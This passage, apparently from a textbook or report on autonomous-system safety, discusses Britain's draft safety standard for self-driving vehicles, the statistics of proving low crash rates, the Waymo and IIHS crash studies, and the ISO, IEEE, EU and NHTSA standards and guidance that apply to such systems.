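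### Britain's Statement of Safety Principles

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires ministers to write a Statement of Safety Principles, which they must consider when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use makes Britain's roads safer.

The second aim concerns the whole road network, so it also depends on how much people travel by road. If the invented taxis replaced average drivers mile for mile, casualties would fall from 100 to 70. But if cheap rides drew people away from trains and the taxis drove 150 million miles instead, there would be 105 casualties, even though the taxis would still be safer per mile than average drivers.

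The government's draft statement, published on 17 June 2026, sets the standard at the safety level of careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. *Automated vehicles* reports that earlier consultations were divided. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had offered three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an at-fault accident, or safer overall than the average driver. Respondents agreed only that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general. When the previous government later proposed the "competent and careful" standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

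The government rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials will be too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term, local collision records are sometimes unreliable, and collision figures are available only after a vehicle is on the road. The draft instead has ten principles, most of which describe how vehicles should behave, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather, behaving predictably and staying within the limits of their design.

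These are reasonable grounds for not making a number the only entry test. But the government is wrong to infer that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles will collectively be as safe as such drivers, and the roads will be safer. Examiners see only a sample of a vehicle's behaviour, and a machine may fail in situations that no examiner would think to try because people handle them easily.

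The consultation closed on 9 September 2026 (*Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety*, 2026). The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the government to lay the final statement before Parliament in 2027, depending on the outcome of the consultation. The standard remains a proposal until Parliament approves it.

### Which human, and on which roads

The average driver is an easy benchmark to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A careful and competent driver is a more demanding benchmark, but that driver's safety is harder to measure. Police records do not sort collisions by how careful each driver usually is, so a real developer would have to estimate the figure of 60 in the table, and could make the taxis pass by estimating 75 instead.

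Regulators could define this driver more precisely. *Automated vehicles* reports that the Dutch vehicle authority, in its work on automated lane keeping, uses as its benchmark a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. One suggestion in British workshops on the standard was to use the advanced driving exam. Assessors could compare a vehicle's behaviour with either benchmark, but would not get a casualty rate from them.

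Comparing a driverless vehicle with the average human driver can mislead if the two use different roads. Suppose human drivers cause 20 casualties per 100 million miles on motorways and 100 on city streets, and do 60% of their driving on motorways. Their combined rate is 52. A driverless lorry that uses only motorways and has a rate of 30 would seem safer than the average driver, even though human drivers on motorways have a rate of 20. Driverless taxis that work on city streets and have a rate of 70 would seem more dangerous than average, even though they cause fewer casualties per mile than human drivers on those streets.

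Under the tenth principle in the British draft, which is meant to prevent both kinds of mistake, comparisons should use similar locations and circumstances, and data representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. By this standard, the crash statistics the government cites from Waymo's American fleet are only indirect evidence about British roads, as the government partly acknowledges. Nolte and colleagues find that the EU's rule for fully automated vehicles ties its criteria to the operational design domain, while UN Regulation No. 157 does not.

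### When a lower average hides a higher risk

The invented taxis cause 34 fewer casualties a year than average drivers among people in vehicles, cyclists and motorcyclists, but four more among pedestrians. A positive risk balance allows this exchange. To reverse the result by weighting, each pedestrian casualty would have to count at least 8.5 times as much as any other. A stricter criterion would require

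$$R_g^{\text{system}} \leq R_g^{\text{human}} \quad \text{for every group } g,$$

where *R* is the risk to that group. The taxis fail it because of the pedestrians. The thermal camera would cut pedestrian casualties from 24 to 18, below the average drivers' 20, so this criterion would make the developer fit it even when ALARP did not. The total would still be 64, too high for parity with careful drivers.

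The British government's position is slightly inconsistent. *Automated vehicles* says that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group of road users, but the sixth draft principle says only that vehicles should avoid a "disproportionate increase in risk to any group". Four extra casualties are a 20% increase on the average driver's record and double the careful driver's. The draft does not specify which comparison applies or how large an increase is disproportionate. A final statement should settle this, since pedestrians bear the extra risk without benefiting from the ride.

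### Koopman's objections and the cost of waiting

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) that a positive risk balance is not enough. He objects that it can transfer risk to vulnerable people, and that good average performance does not excuse negligent driving. If a driverless taxi runs a red light and injures someone, its thousands of safe journeys are no defence, just as they would not be for a human driver. He adds that developers cannot be sure of the balance before deployment, because deaths are too rare for testing to measure their rate reliably.

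Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen have since proposed a definition of safety that covers more than net physical or monetary harm. Nolte and colleagues agree that purely technical definitions can be too narrow, but reply that existing definitions of risk already allow for such concerns. This dispute is partly about vocabulary. The objection about negligence doesn't depend on which definition is used, and seems to require only a second condition alongside the average.

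Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, of the American research organisation RAND, make the case against demanding too much in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They model road deaths under policies that admit automated vehicles once they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. In simplified form, deaths in year *t* are

$$F_t = M_t\left[(1-p_t)h_t + p_t a_t\right],$$

where *M* is the total miles driven, *p* is the automated share of them, and *h* and *a* are the death rates per mile for human drivers and automated vehicles. Kalra and Groves varied how quickly the vehicles spread and improved. Over the long term, the 10% policy saved more lives than the stricter policies in every combination of conditions they explored, in many cases more than half a million. In the short term it did so in nearly all of them.

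Suppose human drivers cause 100 casualties a year in a city. If automated vehicles replaced them now, they would cause 90 in the first year and ten fewer each year after that, for a total of 420 over seven years. If the city instead waited until the vehicles were 75% safer than human drivers, it would have 700 casualties over the same period, even if the technology improved just as quickly without public use.

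But the example assumes that the city knows the starting figure. If the vehicles actually began at 150 and improved at the same rate, early release would cause 840 casualties, 140 more than waiting. Kalra and Groves therefore give a good reason not to wait for near-perfection once a system is known to be safer than people, but not a reason to release one whose safety nobody has established. Their argument is also compatible with Koopman's, because a regulator could accept a modest average improvement and still require the developer to stop its taxis from running red lights.

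The British government similarly warns that a standard above "careful and competent" would delay deployment and its benefits. It does not estimate how long the delay would be or how many casualties it would cause, so readers can't weigh the delay against the gains from a higher standard.

### What inconsistent wording does to a developer

Nolte and colleagues reviewed UN, EU, German and British rules that predate the 2026 UN regulations, and found that none properly defines "safety" or "risk". The UN and EU rules still use the terms fairly consistently, on the understanding that some risk will remain but must not be unreasonable. The British Act also allows some risk, and links it to traffic infractions and public inconvenience as well as injuries.

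The German rules contradict one another. One provision of the implementing regulation forbids operation that endangers life and limb, but no vehicle on a public road could guarantee that it poses no such danger. Another allows the risk typical of local traffic, and an annex requires evidence that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones. A driverless taxi exactly as safe as local drivers would satisfy only the second of these.

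Developers then have to ask the authorities which meaning applies, and Nolte and colleagues warn that a court may have to decide. An absolute reading also discourages sensible compromises. A taxi that stops in every uncertain situation might injure fewer people, but it would block traffic and be little use to passengers. Nolte and colleagues want regulators to correct the contradictions and encourage developers to record the reasons for such trade-offs.

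A developer can make its own safety case less ambiguous by specifying which harms count, who suffers them, and which drivers and roads it uses for comparison. For example, instead of claiming only that its taxis are safe, it could claim that they cause no more than 60 deaths and serious injuries per 100 million miles on this city's streets, including no more than 12 among pedestrians. A reviewer could test that claim, and the invented fleet would fail the test.

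## What testing and operating records can prove

A developer who claims that its taxis cause no more than 60 deaths and serious injuries per 100 million miles can test the claim by driving them and counting these deaths and injuries. The distance needed depends mainly on how rare the counted event is. Five million miles without a death or serious injury would support that claim with 95% confidence. Deaths alone are so much rarer that a large fleet can carry passengers for years before its record provides much evidence about the death rate.

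### How far a fleet must drive without a death

Suppose a fleet causes deaths at a constant rate of *λ* per mile, and what happens on one mile does not affect the next. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is

$$(1-\lambda)^n \approx e^{-\lambda n}.$$

To claim with confidence *C* that the true rate is below *λ*, the developer needs this chance to be no greater than 1 − *C*. A fleet as dangerous as the benchmark would then rarely be lucky enough to produce such a clean record. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

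$$n = \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{\lambda}.$$

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from RAND, applied this reasoning to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. For 95% confidence,

$$n = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

This means that a fleet exactly as dangerous as the benchmark would get this far without a death only one time in 20, not that a fleet with such a record has a 95% chance of being safer than the benchmark.

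A single death changes the calculation. The developer must now ask how often a fleet at the benchmark rate would have one death or none, so the condition becomes

$$e^{-\lambda n}(1+\lambda n) = 0.05.$$

Solving it gives *λn* = 4.74 instead of 3.00. The table extends the calculation to further deaths.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
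| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

If a fleet has one death during a planned run of 275 million miles, the developer's confidence in its safety falls from 95% to 80%. The developer can't restore that confidence by restarting the count after the death, because discarding the miles that led up to a death would eventually make any fleet look safe.

Driving these distances shows only that a fleet is no worse than the benchmark. Showing that it is slightly better takes far more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet whose true death rate is 20% below the human rate would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. For reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, the same test requires 161 million miles.

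In 2016, driving these distances seemed hopeless. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have taken 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. In early 2026, Waymo's fleet was covering four million miles a week. At that rate, 275 million miles takes about 16 months, but 11 billion would still take more than 50 years. A developer that has not yet launched is no better off than one in 2016, because it needs the evidence before it has the fleet to collect it.

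### What a software update does to the evidence

The formula assumes that *λ* stays the same, but a software update can change it. Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles on one version and 75 million on the next, all without a death. The developer reaches the 275 million mark only by counting both versions. Using just the current version's miles, it can't rule out a rate of about four deaths per 100 million miles, nearly four times the benchmark.

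The right answer is usually between these two and depends on what the update changed. If the update changed only how the taxi parks, the miles driven before it are still good evidence of how the taxi brakes for pedestrians. That argument is harder to make for a single neural network like Wayve's, because retraining might affect any part of its behaviour. An update can also improve a system on average while making it worse in particular cases, as happened with Anthropic's classifier.

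Waymo's software has changed during its service. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of a Waymo filing from January 2026, lists the driving system as "Version 10", and a July filing that Platform Aeronaut also copied lists "Version 11". Waymo's published crash statistics combine all its releases. Waymo explains, reasonably, that smaller samples have less statistical power, and adds that recent miles make up most of the total. The combined statistics are fine for measuring the service's record so far, but they are weaker evidence about the next release, for which Waymo relies on a separate evaluation of each new version.

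### Simulation, track tests and road trials

Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers need other methods alongside road driving, including simulation, tests of particular scenarios and pilot schemes. One way to see how these fit together is to write the crash rate as a sum over scenarios:

$$\lambda = \sum_s f_s\, p_s,$$

where *f* is how often scenario *s* arises per mile and *p* is the chance that the system crashes when it does. Road driving shows how often scenarios arise. Simulation can estimate the chance of a crash, because engineers can run a rare scenario thousands of times with different speeds, distances and weather. Track tests put the real car through some of the same scenarios, with dummies in place of people, and so provide a check on the simulation.

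For example, suppose a pedestrian steps out at close range once every 100,000 miles, and the system kills the pedestrian in one of every 2,000 simulated runs. This scenario would cause one death per 200 million miles, a little under half the 2013 benchmark. But suppose the simulated lidar sees dark clothing better than real lidar does, and the real system would kill the pedestrian one time in 500. The scenario would then cause two deaths per 100 million miles, which exceeds the benchmark on its own. Another million simulated runs would not reveal the mistake, because they would all use the same inaccurate lidar model.

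A simulation is credible only for a particular use. Its developer should state its scope, for instance that it models braking on wet roads but not spray on the camera lens. The developer should validate it by comparing its predictions with real measurements that engineers did not use to tune it, and these must cover the conditions in which the developer will rely on the results. If the simulated car stops within half a metre of the real one in 40 track tests on dry tarmac, that is good evidence about braking on dry tarmac, but not about braking on ice or whether the simulated pedestrians move like real ones. The developer should record these limits in the safety case so that nobody uses a result outside them.

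Even a simulator with accurate physics cannot reveal a fault in a scenario that nobody runs. In 2024, Waymo recalled its software after a car hit a utility pole while pulling over in an alley. The software had given poles a low damage score, and neither simulation nor road testing had exposed the problem before the crash. Tests in which cars only drove straight through alleys could easily have missed it.

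The same limit applies to Waymo's simulated evidence about deaths. The company reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own system in place of the human drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the system would not repeat common human mistakes. But the sample contains only crashes that human drivers had, so it leaves out any that only a machine would cause.

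Road trials with a supervisor at the wheel rely partly on modelling, because when the supervisor takes over, engineers have to work out what the car would have done otherwise. Driverless operation avoids this problem, so its records are more valuable as evidence.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo has by far the largest published record, which its own researchers analyse. The latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, to the end of June 2026.

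The analysis compares the taxis' crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo counts the taxis' crashes, regardless of who was at fault, from reports that the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires. The human rates come from police records and official traffic estimates for passenger vehicles, excluding motorways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, since crash rates vary within a city. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that people never report 32% of them to the police.

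Waymo publishes percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, which together give the counts in the table. The intervals come from a simple calculation that treats the human rate as exactly known.

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
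| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The true uncertainty is wider, because these intervals reflect only chance variation in Waymo's crashes. The 32% correction, for example, is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities.

The hypothetical taxis in the previous section harmed more pedestrians than average drivers did, but Waymo's taxis had fewer injury crashes than expected with every group of vulnerable road users: seven with pedestrians against 93 expected, nine with cyclists against 65, and eight with motorcyclists against 43. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes (88 against 169), where a Waymo taxi can do little if the driver behind isn't looking.

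### The Insurance Institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, paid for its own study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The three researchers began with the same federal crash reports, but they read the description of each driverless-car crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, rather than estimating how many crashes human drivers fail to report. At least two of them had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases.

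The reports from July 2021 to December 2024 described 977 separate incidents. The researchers removed those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, along with two that lacked a usable description. Of the remaining 736, they judged 159 to be possibly reportable, and 64 of these involved driverless Waymo cars. They compared these cars with all human drivers in the urban areas around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, again excluding motorways. The Waymo cars had driven 50 million miles and the human drivers 222 billion.

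Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, which is 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). Its injury crash rate was 81% lower (interval 68% to 89%), but that figure is based on only 14 Waymo crashes. In another seven, the severity of any injuries was unknown. Even if all seven had caused injuries, Waymo's injury crash rate would still have been about 72% lower.

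The difference between Waymo's overall crash rate and the human rate varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, though Waymo had only two crashes there.

The IIHS study is more an independent analysis than independent evidence, because its mileage figures for the taxis come from Waymo and its 50 million miles are part of Waymo's 271 million. Waymo had already studied almost the same period in Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) gives Waymo's figure for the reduction in injury crashes as 79%. The two teams had different funders and handled unreported crashes differently but reached almost the same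 result, so Waymo's correction for unreported crashes is unlikely to have produced the advantage. The IIHS paper is a preprint submitted to a journal, while Waymo's earlier paper has passed peer review.

### What the record shows about deaths

At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about

$$271.3 \text{ million} \times \frac{1.09}{100 \text{ million}} \approx 3.0$$

deaths over Waymo's distance. With so few expected, even a record without any deaths would fall just short of 95% confidence.

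The national rate includes motorways, lorries and motorcycles, so human drivers in the same kinds of places are a better comparison for the taxis. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 drivers involved in fatal crashes over their 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, about six drivers would be involved in fatal crashes over 271 million miles. This is higher than the number of deaths partly because a fatal crash between two cars involves two drivers.

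At least two fatal crashes have involved driverless Waymo cars in these areas. In January 2025, according to the website Humanoid Liability, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo in Tempe, near Phoenix, and another vehicle then struck and killed the rider (Boing Boing, 2025). *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) describes a later crash that falls outside the 271 million miles.

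If the taxis were as likely as human drivers to be involved in fatal crashes, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing two or fewer such crashes. That suggests the taxis have an advantage, but it is just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If the count missed one fatal crash, the figure would rise to 15%.

These accounts do not suggest that the taxis caused either death. But the human figure also includes drivers who did nothing wrong, so leaving out such crashes only for the taxis would make the comparison unfair.

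Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths. A fleet with 95% fewer serious crashes will probably have fewer fatal ones, especially if it doesn't speed or drive drunk. But this is an inference, because a system could avoid most ordinary crashes and still have a rare fault that causes deaths. The IIHS study is even weaker evidence about deaths. It found no fatal crashes involving driverless cars, but human drivers would have been involved in only about one over Waymo's 50 million miles.

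### Whether the comparison is fair

Streetsblog USA (2026) called the average-driver benchmark "way too low". Waymo replies that it wants to measure the change from today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare a fleet with either average or careful drivers, but say that beating the average does not by itself make a fleet safe. Waymo would probably still show a reduction against a tougher benchmark. If careful drivers had 40% fewer injury crashes than average drivers, as in the invented example in the previous section, Waymo's 82% reduction would become 70%.

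Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a related objection that comparing new cars full of sensors with human-driven cars, some of them old, may mainly show how well automatic emergency braking works. Waymo points to a study it did with the insurer Swiss Re. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The age of the human-driven cars therefore seems to explain little of the difference, though these results again come from Waymo and a partner.

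The taxis may also drive on easier roads than the human drivers. Both studies leave out motorways, and neither covers places with much snow. Almost half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. But busy city streets can have low limits and high crash rates. Waymo weights its comparison by district to try to account for this, but it can't adjust for the time of day because the traffic data are annual averages.

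Waymo's 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco depends heavily on weighting the human benchmark towards busier districts. That benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure for the wider urban area, which includes Oakland, is 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap, and the weighting probably explains much of the rest. If Waymo had used the IIHS benchmark and corrected only for unreported crashes, the reduction would have been about 64%, which is still large.

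Empty cars also make the taxis look safer, because nobody inside can be hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample of driverless crashes had no occupants. Waymo answers this well by pointing out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues add that having fewer people at risk could be a real benefit to the public, unless the taxis also increase traffic.

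### Harms that crash rates miss

Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) argues that San Francisco's streets have not become safer since Waymo arrived. The city recorded 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, while deaths rose from 26 to 27. These totals are weak evidence about Waymo's taxis because they also depend on how everyone else drives. But the taxis could be safer per mile and still raise a city's casualties if they add enough traffic.

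Waymo's taxis could increase injury crashes even if total traffic grew only slightly. If the taxis have 18% of the human injury-crash rate, 100 taxi miles lead to as many injury crashes as 18 miles of human driving, so injury crashes rise whenever those 100 miles replace fewer than 18 miles of human driving. Waymo is therefore wrong to claim that its service could cause a net increase in crashes only if total traffic grew by more than 80%.

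Crash rates also omit harm caused without contact. Waymo's comparison excludes crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, so a cyclist who swerved around a badly stopped taxi and hit a kerb would not count. Waymo explains that police records omit such crashes for human drivers too, so the comparison is fair, but the harm remains unmeasured. Crash rates leave out traffic jams and blocked ambulances as well. According to Infobae, Koopman complains that overall safety figures can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures.

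An injury count is weak evidence of how well a robotaxi drove. In January 2026, an empty Waymo struck a nine-year-old child crossing a road in a Santa Monica school zone, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator. The child had minor injuries, so the crash appears in Waymo's statistics much like any other minor pedestrian crash. Those statistics don't show whether a careful driver would have slowed down earlier, which matters for Koopman's objection to negligent driving.

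### How far the results apply to other developers

Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies, or to places where Waymo has not yet operated. Other developers use different sensors, software and safety procedures, and choose different roads. A good record for Waymo shows that driverless taxis can have a low crash rate, but competitors still have to show that theirs do.

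Outsiders currently can't compare crash rates across American driverless-car companies. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that companies must report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a rate. IIHS found 41 police-reportable driverless crashes involving Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, but couldn't tell whether 41 was high or low without knowing how far Cruise's cars had travelled. Side-on collisions made up 29% of Cruise's crashes and 17% of Waymo's, but a company can have a larger share of one kind of crash because it has fewer of the others.

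The same statistical method can be used for other autonomous systems, although the results would differ. A drone company could count flight hours instead of miles. To show with 95% confidence that its drones crash less than once every 10,000 hours, it would need about 30,000 hours without a crash. Twenty drones that each flew 500 hours a year would take three years to reach that total, and the company would probably update their software several times during that period.

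## Technical standards and voluntary guidance

Technical standards describe methods that specialists have agreed on for tasks such as analysing hazards or testing a pedestrian detector, so developers rarely have to work these out from scratch. Governments and industry groups also publish guidance on many of the same subjects. Most of these documents are voluntary at first. Some later gain legal force because a regulator, a customer or a court relies on them, while others matter only to companies that choose to follow them.

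### Who writes a standard and who pays

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies, such as Britain's BSI and Germany's DIN. These bodies nominate the experts who draft a standard in a working group, then comment and vote on the drafts. A full ISO standard needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and fails if more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it. Consensus therefore doesn't require unanimity, although the committee must try to resolve serious objections from any important group.

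Developing an ISO standard often takes about three years. When an industry needs something sooner, ISO can issue a publicly available specification (PAS), which requires only a simple majority. ISO must turn a PAS into a full standard or withdraw it within six years.

The experts' employers, not ISO, pay their salaries and travel costs, and the standards bodies fund themselves largely through membership fees and sales. A carmaker can afford to send an engineer to meetings for three years much more easily than a cycling charity can. Still, not everyone involved works for a manufacturer. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, a University of Warwick professor co-led work on a November 2026 ISO standard that gives developers a common way to show that their simulation results are trustworthy.

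Industry consortia usually have a narrower membership. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that General Motors, Ford and Toyota were forming a consortium with SAE International, an engineering society, to draw up safety principles that could eventually help create American regulations. The developers Torc and Zoox later joined this group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC). An AVSC announcement at the time listed the other members as Aurora, GM and its subsidiary Cruise, Lyft, Motional, Uber, Volkswagen and Waymo. All of them had a commercial interest in automated vehicles.

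The consortium's documents can still be useful. AVSC (2026) gives guidance on training remote assistance workers, who advise driverless cars in confusing situations. It recommends baseline topics, assessments and refresher training, and covers screen design and staff well-being. But the membership list above includes no organisation that represents those workers.

### Four standards for four kinds of failure

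The driverless taxi from the safety-case example can fail in several ways, and different standards address them.

| Standard | Failure it addresses | Example in the taxi |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A fault in electronics or software | A short circuit stops the brake controller from responding |
| ISO 21448 | A system works as designed, but the design is inadequate for the situation | The lidar is in perfect order but detects a black coat too late |
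| ISO/PAS 8800 | A machine-learned component gives a wrong or unreliable output | The detector misses a wheelchair user because its training data contained few wheelchairs |
| IEEE 7009 | A system does not fail safely | After losing a sensor, the taxi stops on a level crossing |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the harm could occur, and how easily someone could control the vehicle to avoid it. These ratings determine a grade from A to D, with D requiring the strictest development and testing. In an ordinary car, a driver might correct a slight steering fault, which lowers the grade. The developer of a driverless taxi can't rely on a driver to do this, so the same fault may need a stricter grade.

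ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Before the taxi's near miss, a pedestrian in a black coat on an unlit road was an unknown hazardous scenario. It became a known one once engineers found the cause. A thermal camera that reliably detected the pedestrian would make the scenario non-hazardous. The developer has to make both hazardous groups small enough by redesigning the system to handle known scenarios and searching for unknown ones. Adler and Klaes note that an early version of the standard concentrated on driver assistance and included a warning that higher levels of automation might need further measures. The full standard, published in 2022, also covers driverless vehicles.

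ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for vehicles that use machine learning. It covers a learned component's safety requirements, data, verification and monitoring in use. It also calls for an assurance argument like the one in a safety case.

IEEE 7009, published in 2024 by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, applies to robots and drones as well as vehicles. It describes how to design and test fail-safe mechanisms, and provides a scale from weak to strong for rating a system's ability to fail safely. A drone developer could use it to compare landing immediately with retracing the drone's path when the radio link drops.

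One incident can involve several of these standards. The black coat weakened the lidar signal, but a detector trained on more dark clothing might still have recognised the pedestrian. A developer who treated the standards as separate checklists might fix only the sensor. None of the four sets an acceptance criterion for the whole taxi.

UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083, discussed earlier, help a developer bring such evidence together in one safety case.

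### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

A regulator can cite a standard in a rule or write similar requirements into the rule itself. In October 2026, the American road regulator NHTSA proposed requirements for cyan lamps that show other road users when a vehicle is driving itself. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) says that these follow SAE J3134, a voluntary standard, with some exceptions. Manufacturers would not have to fit the lamps, but any they did fit would have to meet requirements for colour, position, brightness and visibility.

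A rule that cites a standard usually specifies an edition. If the standards committee later corrects a mistake, the old text still applies until the regulator amends the rule. Citing whatever edition is current would avoid this delay, but it would let a private committee change the law without a public vote or consultation.

Contracts can also make a voluntary standard binding. Carmakers often require suppliers to follow ISO 26262, and a supplier that agrees but doesn't comply may be in breach of contract even if no statute mentions the standard. A public authority can similarly require permit applicants to follow a particular standard. Courts may treat compliance with a standard as evidence of reasonable care, or a departure from it as evidence of carelessness, though neither usually settles a negligence claim.

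In European product law, a harmonised standard is one that a European standards body has written at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a product that complies with it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. They can still challenge the product if they have evidence that it doesn't. A manufacturer may use another method, but then has to demonstrate that the method satisfies the law.

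### A warehouse robot under EU law

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, applies from January 2027. It covers warehouse robots but generally not road vehicles, which have their own approval rules. Suppose a company wants to sell a robot that carries pallets around a warehouse where people also work.

The Regulation's essential health and safety requirements are legally binding. Among other things, the robot must not endanger people when its control system fails, and a supervisor must be able to stop it remotely. The Regulation leaves most of the engineering details to standards.

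EN ISO 12100 gives the company a general method for finding hazards and reducing risk. As Adler and Klaes explain, it has three steps that engineers must take in order of preference:

- Make the design inherently safer, for instance by limiting the robot's weight and speed.
- Add protection, such as a laser scanner that stops the robot when someone comes too close.
- Tell users about the remaining risks, for example through warning signs and instructions.

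A warning sign is therefore no substitute for a scanner that the company could reasonably fit. Because the scanner depends on electronics that could malfunction, the company also needs a functional safety standard, such as IEC 61508.

For most machinery, including a robot with a conventionally programmed scanner, the manufacturer can assess conformity itself. It compiles a technical file, signs an EU declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the machine. The customer therefore receives the manufacturer's own declaration, not a certificate from an independent examiner.

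The procedure changes if the robot uses a neural network to recognise people and decide when to stop. The Regulation requires an outside assessment of safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", even if the manufacturer has followed every available standard. The assessor is a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated for this work. It usually examines the design and issues a type-examination certificate, and the manufacturer then declares that each robot it sells matches the approved design. The Regulation doesn't make clear whether a network that learns only before sale counts as "self-evolving". If it doesn't count, the company may not need a certificate at all.

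A notified body also needs criteria to assess the network against. In 2022, Adler and Klaes found that the harmonised standards under the old directive covered conventional programming but not machine learning, so companies struggled to show that learned safety functions complied, even when those functions might have made work safer. The new Regulation mentions machine learning, but the presumption of conformity still depends on a standard that covers it.

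Manufacturers have a reason to choose simpler protection, because it is easier to assess. A robot that stops whenever someone approaches is fairly easy to assess, but it might stand still for much of a busy shift. A robot that steers around people would do more work, but it has to predict where they will walk. The simpler design is often the safer choice, although a company with a better design could find it difficult to prove that it is better.

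Adler and Klaes argue in an article for KAN, the German commission that represents workplace safety in standard-setting, that the law should focus on essential safety claims. Some lower-level requirements might be irrelevant to a particular machine's safety argument and add cost without making the machine safer. Their proposal would suit the pallet robot, but it would also make the notified body's judgment more important, because a claim such as "the robot detects people reliably" leaves a lot open to interpretation.

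### NHTSA's guidance and company self-assessments

In September 2017, NHTSA published *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, voluntary guidance on 12 safety topics. These include the operational design domain, fallback when the system cannot continue, testing, and data recording. The guidance encourages companies to follow ISO and SAE standards but lets them use their own methods.

NHTSA invited companies to publish voluntary safety self-assessments explaining how they handle these topics. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* describes the self-assessment as a "high-level summary" that a company can write without disclosing proprietary information. Many self-assessments lack technical detail partly because NHTSA asked for this kind of summary.

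Preparing a voluntary safety self-assessment costs little compared with developing a driverless car. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) estimates 600 hours of work and about $70,600 in labour. Yet most developers had not published one when the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019) and FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety* (2020) compared the number of reports with the number of companies that held Californian test permits. NHTSA later made its own count, using a broader list of companies still operating in the United States.

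| Date | Self-assessments | Companies counted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 16 | 62 | 26% |
| 2020 | 23 | 66 | 35% |
| October 2024 | 27 | 59 | 46% |

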